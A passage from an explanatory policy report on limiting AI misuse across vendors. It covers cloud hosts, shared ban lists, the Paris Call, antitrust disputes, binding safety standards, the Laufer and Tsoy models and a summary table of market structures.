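Cloud hosts are better able to limit misuse of the largest open-weight models, because few misusers can run those models on their own machines. A host could require customers to keep a model's safeguards in place and close the accounts of those who don't, but it can't control a small model on a home computer. As with AI vendors, one permissive host may be enough for misusers to get around the others' restrictions. When Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit, the unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

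An app store can remove a permissive chatbot, but people can usually still reach it through a browser. Removal would hardly slow down a professional scammer. It might stop more of the casual misuse that appeared when Grok made it convenient, because small obstacles seem to deter many of the people involved.

### Sharing information about misusers

Vendors can also act together, most easily by sharing information about the accounts they ban, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in a few cases. Suppose 40 of every 100 banned groups move to another large vendor and the rest give up. If shared information lets the second vendor catch 30 of those 40, *s* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, as long as those 30 don't download a model instead.

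A security researcher whom one AI vendor bans by mistake can currently go to another. If vendors shared a list of banned users, that researcher might lose access to all of them. Vendors could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence behind each ban and letting each company decide for itself.

US companies may worry that sharing information about threats breaks antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 that would narrowly exempt AI companies that share this information.

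### Joint commitments and the Paris Call

A promise by every vendor to stay strict is harder to keep. In the four-vendor market, each vendor earns 150 while all of them keep the promise, and the first to break it earns 175. A penalty worth more than 25 would make breaking it unprofitable. Without a penalty, each vendor has the same incentives as before the promise, unless breaking it would be embarrassing enough to deter the company.

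Recent commitments mostly lack such a penalty. In late September 2026, leading AI and technology companies signed a "morally binding" agreement to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Its text, published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models under their control. They also acknowledge that people may remove a model's safeguards. The signatories recognise the value of doing more to share information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

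None of this obliges a developer to ban a particular use or close anyone's account. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Who signed the declaration matters at least as much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Grok's maker aren't on the published lists either. The declaration therefore leaves out several of the suppliers a misuser would be most likely to try next, though Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that it remains open to new signatories.

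Hugging Face's signature may be the most useful for reducing displacement, because the site hosts thousands of models that users have modified to stop refusing requests. The company has acknowledged the problem and could remove many of these models if it chose to make a rule against them.

### What antitrust law allows

In the autumn of 2026, some AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down AI development together. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao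 (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Grok's maker of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

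The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or counts as ordinary safety cooperation.

These disputes are about slowing down development, which would deprive honest customers of better products. A joint ban on phishing would deprive them of almost nothing, so it should be much easier to defend. A joint ban on a disputed use, such as military work or political campaigning, is riskier because it could leave a lawful customer with no supplier, which looks more like a boycott.

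Letting vendors agree on any policy they like could also lead them to loosen their restrictions. If all four vendors in the example became permissive together, honest customers would have no stricter vendor to switch to. Each vendor would earn 150 from honest customers and 25 from risky ones, or 175 in total, compared with 150 if all stayed strict. Competition would undermine an agreement to be permissive, because the first vendor to become strict again would attract many of the others' honest customers.

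### A binding minimum standard

A legal minimum applies even to vendors that would never sign a voluntary commitment. A government could, for example, require every vendor to monitor for fraud and close fraudsters' accounts, and fine vendors that don't. An expected fine of just over 25 would keep four equal vendors strict, but it would have to exceed 50 with six vendors and 100 for a newcomer with no honest customers. A regulator should therefore set the fine high enough to deter the vendor with the least to lose.

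A badly placed safety standard might make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, with the specialist building on the developer's work. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

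Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, and their costs and revenue follow the simplest version of the model. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.4. The developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04.

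If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to raise that to 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. Both prefer this outcome, but neither could trust the other to do its share without a legal requirement. This could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy doesn't find that weak standards backfire. In that model, a minimum below the level of safety that firms already choose changes nothing, and a higher one increases investment. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues treating costs more simply and not modelling competition among firms directly. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, so backfiring is a risk rather than an established effect. For use restrictions, the safest precaution is to avoid placing the whole duty on companies that build apps with someone else's model. If they carried all of it, the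 model's developer might relax its own monitoring, even though it can see patterns across many apps.

Both papers assume that buyers or firms gain from safety, as they do when it prevents accidents. When the victims are outsiders, vendors gain much less from a standard and have more reason to evade it. A very strict standard could also drive some vendors out of the market, as Tsoy warns. In the vendor example, this would make the remaining vendors stricter, since each would have more honest customers to lose. But it would also protect them from competition, as critics of "moat-digging" fear.

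A standard still works only where it is enforced, as the age-verification laws and Massachusetts's menthol ban showed. Under a national standard for AI, people could still use foreign vendors and models they had already downloaded. The standard would probably reduce displacement among a country's own vendors much more than the Paris Call, but it wouldn't do much to stop someone willing to run a model at home.

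The table shows what to expect from each market structure. The entries follow from the examples and the evidence on other markets, but nobody has measured them for AI.

| Market structure | Separation | Displacement | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large strict vendors, no good alternative | Low, as risky customers stay and vendors block their misuse | Low | Large |
| Many hosted vendors, little liability | High | High, as one permissive vendor can serve everyone | Small |
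| Honest buyers indifferent to enforcement, little liability | Low, as most vendors stop enforcing | Low, as vendors stop little misuse | Close to zero |
| Strict vendors and an equally good open-weight model | High among determined misusers | High for organised misuse, lower for casual misuse | Small, mostly casual misuse |
| Strict vendors and a much weaker open-weight model | Moderate | High for easy tasks, low for hard ones | Moderate to large, until the open model catches up |
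| Large buyer that demands fewer restrictions | Moderate, as some vendors accept its terms | High for the uses it wants | Small for those uses |
| Liability or insurance that reaches every vendor | Low | Low among hosted vendors, higher to downloaded models | Large if open-weight models are weak |
| Chokepoints that cut off permissive vendors | Low among hosted vendors | Mostly to small downloaded models and other hosts | Moderate to large |
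| Joint commitment without the permissive suppliers | High | High, but lower where members share information | Small to moderate |
| Binding standard in one country | Low within the country | Mostly to foreign vendors and downloaded models | Moderate, depending on enforcement |
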